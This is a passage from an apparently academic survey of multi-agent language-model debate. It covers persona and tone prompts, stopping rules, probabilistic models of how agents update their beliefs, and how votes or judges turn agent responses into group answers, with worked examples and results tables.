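| MMLU | 76.5% | −1.3 points | −4.2 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.3% | −4.4 points | −7.3 points |

Having any of these personas lowered accuracy, but teams with more varied personas lost less, so variety wasn't the cause. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a character uses capacity that a small model needs for the task, and that similar characters add similar errors, which a vote can't remove. The loss was smaller in stronger models. Prompt length explained little of the loss, since the descriptions had only 11 to 19 words and their length accounted for under 9% of the differences between personas.

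Teams with more varied personas also did not disagree more in their opening answers. Within a model, the correlation between a team's variety and its round-0 disagreement was −0.01. The agents could still have reached the same answers by different reasoning, but that would be of limited use in a debate. Every persona in the test came from the unusual set, so the result does not show how ordinary professions would do.

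Results from open discussion are more favourable to personas. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), agents with varied personas wrote comments that were less alike, with an average text similarity of 0.458 over the first 15 comments. The paper interprets this as a wider range of ideas. But text similarity also depends on vocabulary and style, and online discussions have no single right answer for the comments to converge on.

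*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) built its personas from groups of similar answers in human surveys. These personas raised a measure of the agents' diversity before deliberation from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level of about 18.8, but the paper's measure of deliberation quality did not improve. The agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered, while their agreement about what to do did not change significantly. People in the comparison groups showed the opposite pattern.

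One remedy is to give each agent a distinct reasoning strategy as well as a persona. Motger and colleagues describe a system whose designers did this after finding that personas alone might not produce different reasoning. Instructions such as "solve this with algebra" or "work backwards" are also easier to check than a persona, because the response shows whether the agent followed them.

### Friendly and hostile instructions

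Qian tested whether changing agents' tone changes their answers. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. None of the questions has a correct answer. Some committees consisted of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and others of three different GPT-5.6 models. Mixed committees combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

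Every agent first answered without a tone instruction. The agents then took turns replying to each other, for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. A preset schedule assigned each turn a friendly, neutral or hostile tone, regardless of the earlier messages.

To separate wording from position, Qian had agents write four things in each turn: a reply to the peer, a label for how much they agreed with the peer's message, their current option on the survey question, and a paragraph explaining their position. Only the reply went to the other agents. An agent could agree strongly with a message without changing its option, or attack an argument whose conclusion it shared. In one hostile turn, GPT-5.6 Terra disputed two of Inkling's reasons for valuing girls' education equally but chose the label "strongly agree", because both models rejected the survey statement.

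Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions. It chose the same label as the agent in 81.8–92.2% of cases, so the labels mostly matched the text. The table gives the results for pairs. The last column combines all tones and is calculated from the published counts.

| Pairs drawn from | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Same option at the end |
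|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 94.6% |
| One model family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 92.2% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 94.5% |

Agents, including those in groups of three, reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. Hostility mostly turned strong agreement into agreement with reservations, although agents in mixed committees moved to qualified disagreement more often. They disagreed strongly in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

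Agents finished with their original option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. Because Qian combined the tones in these figures, we can't tell whether hostility itself changed any options, but so few changed that its effect can't have been large.

Agents that changed options had usually conceded. In pairs of GPT models, agents that strongly agreed with a peer's qualified objection switched options every time; in mixed pairs, they switched 55% of the time. Each rate is based on 20 or fewer cases. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". It switched to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out what the survey question ordinarily means, so the new information was more about the question than the ethics.

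Since an agent can become less sure without switching options, Qian also measured the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling gave to each option, using separate requests without the tone instruction. The average probability of the option an agent already held rose slightly between turns, from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling.

In a further test, each model rated its own earlier position paragraph from 1 to 7 after reading either the peer's argument or neutral filler of similar length. When both sides were in qualified disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's average barely changed. Arguments could therefore weaken Qwen's support for its reasons without changing the option it chose.

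In a final experiment on 300 cases, Qian privately instructed one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the peer's main conclusion. The peer then disagreed in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% in the original debates, and changed its option in 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

Some of this stability probably comes from the setup. Qwen gave the option it chose a probability of 45.9% before answering and 93.0% once its own answer was in the context. The prompt also asked agents not to change position merely because they had to report it. Agents that had started with the same option had little reason to switch, and peers can't point out an error in a survey answer the way they can in a calculation.

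### Instructions about trust and influence

Shen and colleagues found much larger effects on final answers when their prompts described the relationships between agents. The prompts gave every pair of agents a score of −1 or +1 for attitude, trust or influence, to tell them how much to like, trust or follow one another. With three agents, the scores can be all positive, all negative or mixed. The researchers kept the models, the topology and the number of rounds the same.

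The clearest result comes from testing a team of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Changing all influence scores from negative to positive raised the share of initially disputed questions that ended in unanimous agreement from 33.8% to 76.9%. The share of these agreements that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Multiplying these rates shows that correct agreement roughly doubled, from 22.6% to 44.9% of disputed questions, while wrong agreement nearly tripled, from 11.2% to 32.0%. Rewording or reordering the prompt changed the size of the increase in agreement, but not its direction.

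Assigning agents positive relationships could give better results than assigning hostile ones, but worse results than not mentioning relationships at all. Shen and colleagues compared majority votes under all-positive scores with majority votes when the prompts mentioned no relationships, using two teams, two sets of factual questions and the three kinds of relationship. The positive scores lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Stating that all relationships were neutral lowered both accuracy and agreement in all 12, so it is not a substitute for leaving relationships out of the prompt.

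Several differences could explain why final answers changed so much more here than in Qian's experiment. The influence scores bear directly on whether to adopt a peer's recommendation, while a friendly or hostile tone mainly concerns how to reply to it. The scores were also present in every round, including the first. Finally, Shen and colleagues counted agreement only on questions that began with a disagreement, so there was always room for an answer to change.

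### Prompts for studying the exchange

When an agent is assigned a position, its last response is a poor measure of what it learned. Suppose two agents defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and stay in role. Exactly one is right in every round, so their mean accuracy is always 50%, even if one has read a decisive proof that its answer is wrong. Their answers show only that they followed their instructions, though a judge can still use their arguments.

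A study of how information passes between agents should therefore give them identical neutral prompts. *More Is Not More* provides a simple example, a prompt that asks agents to respond to the discussion without telling them to disagree, take sides or reach consensus.

A study of roles should change only the role between conditions. It can generate round 0 without roles, start every condition from those saved responses, and add the role in the first revision round. If a persona must be present from the start, the study should report round-0 accuracy for each condition, since better opening answers could otherwise look like a benefit of debate. It should also rotate assigned positions among the agents so that no side always has the stronger model or always speaks last.

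Testing a role also requires several wordings of its prompt. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, the effects of individual personas differed by as much as 21 points, so a result from one "doctor" or one "hostile" prompt may be weak evidence about doctors or hostility in general.

When a design needs assigned positions, the researcher can ask each agent for its own answer after the debate, in a separate call without the role prompt. That call should also leave out the agent's earlier speeches, because Qian's probabilities show how strongly a model's previous answer can bias it toward repeating that answer. The call can still include the peers' arguments, and running the same call without them shows what the model would have answered anyway.

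## Choosing the number of rounds

The last setting of the loop is *T*, the number of revision rounds. A designer can fix it in advance or have a program determine when to stop for each question.

### Fixed and adaptive stopping

With five agents and a fixed *T* of 3, every question takes 20 calls, including those on which all five agents gave the same answer in round 0. Three common rules avoid some of this cost:

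1. Debate only if the agents disagree in round 0, and then run all *T* revision rounds.
2. Check after every round and stop as soon as all agents agree.
3. Stop once a whole round has passed in which no agent changed its answer.

Suppose the agents disagree on 30% of questions in round 0, and each revision round settles half of the remaining disagreements. The first rule then averages 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 calls per question, and the second averages 5 + 5 × (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075) ≈ 7.6.

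The third rule also ends debates in which the agents have settled on different answers, whereas the second would run them to the limit. But the third rule needs at least one revision round on every question. One round without changes is also weak evidence of stability, because responses are random draws. If each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of switching in any round, all five keep their answers with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An adaptive rule still needs a maximum *T* because some debates never settle. For example, two agents that defer to each other can swap answers in every simultaneous round.

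A program can also use confidence to decide when to stop. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the leader, answers first, and the program checks the tokens in its final answer. If any of them had a low probability, or if the model spread its probability widely over the alternatives, the leader consults a peer that looks for errors, then a supportive peer, and optionally an expert, stopping as soon as its answer passes the check. The method uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, and Yoa and colleagues report accuracy on a par with full debate.

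They also prove a lower bound on the gain. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, consults a correct peer on 60% of those, and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate when it does, accuracy rises by at least 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 3.6 points. But the proof assumes that correct peers help and that the others do no harm on average, so it can't show that consulting peers is worthwhile.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows its stopping rule from Abraham Wald's sequential test, which collects observations until the evidence for one hypothesis over another crosses a preset bound. The classical test assumes independent observations, but agents' answers are not independent once the agents have read one another's.

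None of these rules helps when every agent confidently makes the same mistake, as copies of a strong model often do. The debate then stops before the agents respond to each other's answers.

### How stopping at agreement biases a study

Stopping the debate once the models agree is a sensible way to save computation when only the final answer matters. But in a study of how the exchange between models affects their answers, this stopping rule can produce an improvement that the exchange did not cause.

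Stopping a debate once the agents agree can change their mean accuracy even if they ignore each other. Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question afresh in every round, independently of each other, each with a 0.6 probability of being right. In any round, both are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so a program that runs until they agree ends on the right answer with probability 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. Mean individual accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. If each agent had a 0.4 probability of being right, it would fall from 40% to 31%. The stopping rule works like a vote, so a study that leaves out aggregation in order to observe the agents reintroduces it by using this rule.

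Plots of accuracy by round can also be misleading. If the score for round 3 includes only the debates still running, it covers the questions on which agents disagreed longest, which are probably harder than average. Accuracy then appears to fall even if no agent gets worse. Carrying forward the final answers from stopped debates avoids this problem, but it assumes that agents who agreed would never have changed their answers. Li and colleagues found that this was nearly true of GPT-3.5, but the assumption needs checking for other models.

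Both problems disappear if every question runs for the same number of rounds. The researcher can then apply each stopping rule to the saved answers, since a rule only determines where the transcript ends. One set of runs is enough to measure the accuracy and compute use of every rule.

### An early curve

Du and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of rounds for three agents on 100 arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose with each round up to the fourth, then stayed about the same. If they count the opening answers as a round, as their code does, accuracy improved over three rounds of revision.

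This curve comes from one task and one model from early 2023, and it does not separate the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of trying again. Du and colleagues also noted that agents are not guaranteed to converge, and that agents that had converged on a wrong answer confidently affirmed it. Whether a curve should rise at all depends on how agents use the answers they read.

### A model in which repetition is neutral

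Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Write $\alpha_{i,k}^t$ for agent *i*'s count for answer *k* in round *t*. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities $\theta_i^t$ from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts, then draws an answer from those probabilities:

$$\theta_i^t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha_i^t), \qquad a(z_i^t) \sim \text{Categorical}(\theta_i^t).$$

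A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities. Larger counts keep the draws closer to their average, so they represent a firmer belief. Averaged over the first draw, the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. Its belief in the right answer is therefore

$$p_i^t = \frac{\alpha_{i,\text{right}}^t}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}^t}.$$

After reading the previous round's answers, including its own, the agent adds one count for each: $\alpha_i^t = \alpha_i^{t-1} + c_i^t$, where $c_i^t$ is the tally of those answers.

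The theorem states that if the average belief of the agents whose answers agent *i* counts equals agent *i*'s own belief, its expected belief does not change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_i^t \mid \text{past}\,] = p_i^{t-1}.$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. To prove the property, suppose the agent has *S* counts in total and reads *n* answers, each right with average probability *p*. Its expected belief afterwards is (*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*.

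For example, take three fully connected copies that each start with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that *p* = 0.6. Their three answers add 1.8 right and 1.2 wrong counts in expectation. That makes 4.8 out of 8, which is again 0.6. Individual debates do move:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.5 |
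| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.75 |

The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so early draws have the most influence. In the first round, three right answers raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.75. After ten rounds the urn holds 35 counts, and the same three answers would raise a belief of 0.6 only to 0.63. Beliefs can therefore stabilise even if the debate has not moved them closer to the right answer.

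An exchange can make the majority vote slightly less accurate. The three agents' majority is right with probability 0.648 in round 0 and 0.642 after one exchange, because all three then share whichever belief the first answers produced.

The theorem's condition holds for fully connected copies and for agents that see only their own answers, but it can fail on a ring. Choi and colleagues give an example with four agents in which only agent 1 has answered correctly, leaving beliefs of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Agent 3 reads two neighbours with higher beliefs, so its expected belief rises to 0.25. Agents 2 and 4 both read agent 3, so their expected beliefs fall to 0.375. The average stays at 0.35, so the ring only evens out the beliefs. A star can shift the average because every other agent reads the hub. This fits the small advantage that Li and colleagues found when they put the stronger model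 at the hub.

### Comparing the model with real debates

To test the model, Choi and colleagues tracked the mean individual accuracy of five fully connected agents and described the curves as essentially flat. The table gives their figures for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column is an estimate of round 0 accuracy from five independent runs of a single agent.

| Task | Independent answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
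|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

Most rows are flat from round 2 on, though formal logic keeps falling. The published curves omit the largest change in the debate because they start at round 1, which in this numbering already follows an exchange. Between the independent answers (round 0) and round 1, arithmetic drops by 27 points and GSM8K by 10, which would not happen in a neutral process. Responses that hit the 512-token limit or lacked a readable answer may explain part of the drop.

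In a second, more direct test, Choi and colleagues took the agents' answers at one point in a sparse debate on formal logic, generated the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy of those five runs with the accuracy before the round. In six such comparisons across two models, accuracy changed by −0.5 to +2.3 points, which is close to neutral.

Flat averages are still weak support for the model, since belief could rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones. A sharper prediction of the model is that each additional right answer among the peers should raise the chance of a right revision by the same amount, because each adds one count. In Hao and colleagues' test with four constructed answers, however, the first, second and third right peer raised accuracy by 8, 47 and 28 points. The agents responded much more strongly once no wrong answer could have more supporters than the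 right one, which looks more like following a majority than adding counts.

The model's counts also accumulate over the whole debate, whereas the prompts in these experiments contained only the previous round's responses. So the real curves probably flatten more because the agents come to agree than because old answers outweigh new ones.

### Protecting right answers and following the majority

If unbiased exchange does not improve accuracy, a designer can try to bias it toward correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested three ways. The oracle rule freezes an agent's response once it is correct, which requires the answer key, so the rule serves only as an upper reference point. Under the conformist rule, an agent keeps its response if it matched the previous round's majority. Under the follower rule, each agent adopts the majority response with probability 30% and otherwise revises as usual.

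The table gives accuracy after a final vote for five fully connected Qwen2.5-7B agents and five revision rounds.

| Rule | Average of seven tasks | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.8% | 67.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Conformist | 75.2% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 50.8% |
| Follower | 75.8% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 54.0% |
| Oracle | 82.9% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 68.3% |

About nine-tenths of the follower rule's gain comes from arithmetic and GSM8K, the two tasks where plain debate had reduced accuracy the most. Both practical rules also scored just below a vote on the opening answers, which averaged 76.9%. The rules seem to work mainly by preventing subversions.

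The oracle's score does not show what better judgement could achieve, because the rule gives wrong agents another try in every round and never lets right ones change to a wrong answer. Even an agent guessing at random among four options would be right 82% of the time after six tries.

### Shared concepts and correct seeds

Estornell and Liu treat each response as the expression of a hidden concept, meaning a way of understanding the question. In the problem about Alice's walk up and down the hill, one concept is total distance divided by total time, and another is the average of the two speeds. Hu and colleagues (2025) use the same idea. In the version of their result that Yoa and colleagues restate, an agent reads the responses $z_j^t$ and weighs each concept by how well it explains all of them, then writes its next response according to these weights. Its odds between two concepts, *θ*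 and *θ′*, become

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid x, Z^t)}{P(\theta' \mid x, Z^t)} = \frac{P(\theta \mid x)}{P(\theta' \mid x)} \prod_{j=1}^{N} \frac{P(z_j^t \mid \theta)}{P(z_j^t \mid \theta')}.$$

Here each response multiplies the agent's odds, whereas in the urn it adds to a count. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a right and a wrong concept, and each response is three times as likely under the concept it expresses as under the other. If zero, one, two or three of its four peers are right, the agent's belief in the right concept becomes 1%, 10%, 50% or 90%. These steps of 9, 40 and 40 points are much closer to Hao and colleagues' measurements than equal steps would be.

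The multiplication also counts identical responses as separate evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that similar agents therefore tend to settle on the view most of them held at the start. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that, as a result, the debate quickly becomes static and falls back on its initial majority. If that majority shares a misconception, further rounds reinforce it.

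Hu and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. They assume a "correct seed", at least one opening response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. Their first theorem states that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when the pool of responses contains such a seed than when it doesn't. The urn also has this property. In the three-agent example, belief ends at 0.5 with one right answer and 0.375 with none, yet the overall average doesn't change. The first theorem therefore doesn't imply that accuracy rises from round to round.

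Yoa and colleagues also prove a second, stronger theorem: under additional conditions they describe as mild, the debate is more likely to be right than a vote on round 0. A seed alone could not ensure this. In the example with even odds, one right response and two wrong ones leave belief in the right concept at only 25%, but it rises to 69% if the right response is a full calculation that would be 20 times less likely under the wrong concept. The two theories therefore differ on whether right responses influence their readers more than wrong ones do.

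### Adding confidence or critique to the counts

Two papers from January 2026 change the urn so that more rounds can raise expected belief in the right answer. Zhu and colleagues have each agent state its confidence and multiply its count by that number. Expected belief then rises if right answers come with higher confidence on average. In the three-agent example, a weight of 0.9 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones raises expected belief from 0.6 to about 0.627 in one round.

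Language models often state high confidence when they are wrong, and an agent may ignore or misuse its peers' stated confidence. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents with one reward for confidence that matched correctness and another for correct answers after reading peers' responses. They also made the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five that covered the most distinct options. The table shows results for five Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds, including the opening one.

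| Method | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on opening answers | 90.8% | 80.8% | 76.4% | 33.5% |
| Plain debate | 84.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 33.9% |
| Trained with confidence | 91.0% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 35.0% |
| Trained with confidence, varied openings | 93.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 36.1% |
| Trained without confidence, varied openings | 89.3% | 77.6% | 75.2% | 35.3% |

The last two rows give the best evidence that confidence helps, because both use training and varied openings. Across two models and eight test sets, the version with confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 cases. The lead over voting is harder to interpret because the varied openings draw on ten samples, while the vote uses five.

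During training, the agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and gave only a final answer, so Zhu and colleagues rewarded words and phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". Because of this reward, these phrases in the transcripts are not evidence that an agent considered its peers' reasoning.

Liu and colleagues add what they call private critique, which is the agent's own assessment of the responses it has read. In their version of the urn, the critique adds *m* counts of its own, and each of the *n* answers adds *w*. Let *δ* be the number of critique counts that go to the right answer, in expectation, minus the *mp* it would receive if the critique merely repeated the agent's belief. Then

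$$\mathbb{E}[p^t] = p^{t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + m + wn}.$$

Suppose the critique adds one count to the three-agent example and gives 0.8 of it to the right answer. Then *δ* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and belief rises by 0.2/9, to 0.622. If *δ* stays at 0.2, belief reaches 0.649 after three rounds and 0.695 after ten, so more than half of the ten-round gain comes in the first three. The agents' answers also become more alike with each round, which weakens a vote. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why accuracy often peaks early and then declines. However, the slowdown in the formula comes from the accumulated counts, so the formula has the same problem with memory as the urn.

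To increase *δ*, they showed a model pairs of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for giving the correct final answer. They compared it with a model trained only to solve problems alone. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the ordinary Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 54.2% in the opening vote to 53.6% after one debate round, while the debate-trained model's rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. On all but one of the tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell for both kinds of model.

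The averages weight small and large tests equally. On MATH500, the largest of the four tests, the debate-trained 8B model gained only 0.2 points, and the debate-trained 4B model lost 1.1.

Extra rounds did not improve summaries of news articles either. With ordinary training, a standard score for word overlap with a reference summary fell from 35.8 to 34.5 after one revision round and to 32.8 after two. The decline was almost the same with debate training. Choi and colleagues had found roughly steady scores on 30 such articles.

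In both papers, the upward drift comes mainly from training, so a designer using an off-the-shelf model can't assume that more rounds will produce it.

### What later rounds have left to recover

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from what round 0 contains. They split the questions into three groups: the opening vote is right, the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, or no agent is right. They call the share in the second group the recoverable headroom. The gain over voting is then

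$$\text{gain} = H R + M I - V L.$$

Here *H*, *M* and *V* are the shares of questions with headroom, with no right initial answer and with a right vote. *R* and *I* are the rates at which the debate ends up right in the first two groups, and *L* is the rate at which it ends up wrong in the third. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, 12 have headroom and 18 have no right initial answer. A debate that ends up right on 6 of the 12 and 2 of the 18, but wrong on 4 of the 70, gains 4 percentage points over the vote. The equation shows where a gain or loss came from, but it can't be used to predict one because it holds for any debate.

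It also helps to explain why curves flatten. In one experiment, four agents debated 300 questions from a corrected version of MMLU. The agents were copies of one model with small random changes to their weights, and they were chosen because their answers complemented one another.

| Model | Measure | Round 0 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Vote is right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
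| Qwen3-4B | At least one agent is right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Vote is right | 55.3% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | At least one agent is right | 70.0% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

Qwen's headroom, the gap between the share of questions with any right answer and the vote's accuracy, started at 11.7 points. By round 5 the vote had gained 4.0 points, while the share of questions with any right answer had fallen by 7.7. No minority of agents still held a right answer, so a sixth round could improve the vote only if agents found new right answers. Most of OLMo's headroom had disappeared by round 3.

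Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step to the saved answers of every round, over five benchmarks and four teams. The score was 76.45% for round 0, 78.34% for round 2 and 78.52% for round 3. Because the judging step was the same each time, the gain of about two points came from the rounds after round 0, which added extra attempts as well as the exchange.

In another set of tests, Zhao and colleagues examined whether agents judge arguments or only count answers. They fixed the question, the agent's first response and the candidate answers, and varied only the peers' text. They used matched right and wrong arguments of equal length, with every stated answer removed. With two models and two test sets, the log-odds of the right answer were between 2.0 and 5.5 higher after the right argument. In natural logarithms, a difference of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about seven.

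This rules out pure counting, since the arguments contained no answers to count. It doesn't show that the agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, because an agent that accepted every argument would produce the same gap. A test of judgement would have to compare how far a right argument moves an agent towards the right answer with how far a wrong one moves it away. Hao and colleagues found that plausible false arguments persuade all three of their models, which suggests that the second effect is often large.

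### Choosing and reporting *T*

For a system that has to give good answers, a pilot is a better guide than any of these theories. The pilot can run three or four revision rounds, without early stopping, on a few hundred questions with known answers. A good choice is then the smallest *T* after which the next round doesn't improve the answers enough to justify the extra computation. The candidates should include *T* = 0, a vote without any exchange. The final score should come from different questions, because picking the best of several rounds on one set inflates the score on that set.

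Small gains from an extra round need to be tested against chance. Suppose a third round changes the group's answer from wrong to right on 12 of 300 questions and from right to wrong on 8. The net gain is 4 questions, or 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √20/300, or 1.5 percentage points. The gain is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't justify a third round.

A study of the exchange should use the same *T* for every question. One revision round is enough to measure how agents respond to what they read, and it keeps the possible causes of each change easy to trace. Two or three rounds show whether the changes last. A study of how answers spread needs enough rounds for an answer to travel between the two agents furthest apart in the graph. This takes one round if every agent is connected to every other, and three in a two-way ring of six agents.

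Whatever the choice, a paper should report these figures for every round, including round 0:

- mean individual accuracy, and the share of responses without a readable answer;
- the number of corrections and subversions since the previous round;
- the share of questions on which all agents agree, split into right and wrong;
- the share on which at least one agent is right;
- the tokens read and written.

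## Ending with or without a final group answer

The last revision round leaves *N* responses. Most designers then apply the map *A* to turn them into one group answer. Researchers can also skip this step and score each agent's response, which shows the effect of the exchange more clearly.

### Votes, judges and required agreement

Motger and colleagues separate the question of who makes the final decision from how it is made. In 52.3% of the 151 approaches they counted, the agents decide together, and in 39.1% a judge decides. Another 4.0% combine the two, usually by calling a judge only when the agents tie or fail to agree in time. The remaining 4.6% use rarer arrangements, such as leaving the decision to a user. The review has no separate category for debates designed to end without a group answer.

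Only 97 of the approaches have a definite rule for reaching the answer.

| Rule | Share of the 97 | Group answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% | The answer most agents give |
| Consensus | 20.6% | The answer on which the agents agree, within a limit on rounds |
| Argument evaluation | 13.4% | A judge's verdict or summary |
| Scoring | 10.3% | The response with the best combined score |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% | The answer with the largest total weight |
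| Average | 4.1% | The mean of numerical answers |

Majority and weighted votes share one formula,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbf{1}[a(z_i^T) = k],$$

with every weight $w_i$ equal to 1 in a majority vote. Designers often base the weights on an agent's confidence or on how consistently it has answered across rounds. The weights have to differ a lot to change the result. If agents reported a confidence of 99 for right answers and 97 for wrong ones, for example, three agents that share a wrong answer would still outvote two right ones, by 291 to 198.

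A judge is one more model call that draws the group answer from its own distribution $p_J(\cdot \mid r_J, x, Z^0, \dots, Z^T)$. In *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), a proposer and a critic interact for three rounds, and a judge selects one of their responses. Scoring each agent makes sense only if every agent answers the question, but the prompts in this setup ask only the proposer for a solution, so the critic may have no answer to score.

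A consensus rule also controls when the debate stops, so it affects the responses. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen and colleagues compared consensus with voting on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether Japanese statutes support a claim. Under the consensus rule, three agents debated until they all agreed, but if they reached the turn limit first, the program accepted agreement above 66%. Under the voting rule, they debated for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the candidate solutions. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, alongside the accuracy of a majority vote over three independent samples.

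| Model | Independent samples | Debate, consensus | Debate, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit from having to agree, while voting protects smaller models from agreeing too readily. The way the program counts answers probably explains little of this pattern. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three agents always agree, which already exceeds 66%, so the consensus fallback returns the same answer as a simple majority. The consensus and voting setups differ mainly in the agents' instructions and the length of the debate. The gap for Qwen3-8B is also only about two points, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5 over three runs.

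### How a group answer hides the exchange

Without aggregation, the natural score is mean individual accuracy. For *Q* questions with right answers $y_q$, it is

$$M_t = \frac{1}{NQ} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(z_{i,q}^t) = y_q].$$

Let *C* be the number of answers that were wrong in round 0 and right in round *T*, and *S* the number that went the other way. Then

$$M_T - M_0 = \frac{C - S}{NQ},$$

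so the change in the score is exactly the balance of corrections and subversions. A majority vote has no such link to individual changes. It registers a change only when the right answer gains or loses the lead on a question.

Suppose five agents answer two questions, each with two options. The table shows three ways the number of right answers could change during a debate.

| Right answers in round 0 | Right answers in round *T* | Mean individual accuracy | Majority vote |
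|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 50% → 70% | 50% → 50% |
| 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 60% → 60% | 50% → 100% |
| 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 30% → 40% | 50% → 0% |

In the first row, two agents correct their answers where the majority was already right, so the accuracy of the majority vote does not change. In the second row, the agents lose two right answers on a question where the majority stays correct and gain two where they create a correct majority. Majority-vote accuracy doubles, while the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In the third row, the two measures move in opposite directions.

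A vote also adds accuracy of its own. If five agents independently answer a two-option question and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.683. Comparing the final vote of a debate with a single agent would then show a gain of 8 points even if no agent had read a word from its peers. Choi and colleagues prove that when each agent is right with probability *p* > 1/2, the majority is right with probability at least

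$$1 - e^{-2N(p - 1/2)^2}.$$

This bound approaches 1 as the team grows, but it is very loose for small teams. For five agents at *p* = 0.6, it guarantees a probability of only 9.5%.

A judge's own ability also affects the result. Suppose two agents give different answers to every question, one of them is always right, and neither changes its answer. If a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time, the debate scores 80%, while mean individual accuracy stays at 50%. The judge may have used the agents' arguments, or it may have been able to answer the questions without them. Giving the same judge the round-0 responses measures its accuracy before any exchange.

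The difference between individual and group scores also helps reconcile two theorems that Yoa and colleagues describe as seemingly opposed, the martingale theorem and the theorem that debate can beat a vote on round 0. Both can be true because a group answer can improve while the agents' average accuracy stays the same, as in the second row of the table.

The two measures also differ in real debates. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, full debate made agents individually more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but the vote was equally accurate in both conditions. A vote also gives the same answer whether a wrong majority is narrow or unanimous. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models. Debate slightly improved on the initial vote but made unanimous wrong answers 3.1–7.4 percentage points more common than in the reflection control.

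### Debate against voting on seven tasks

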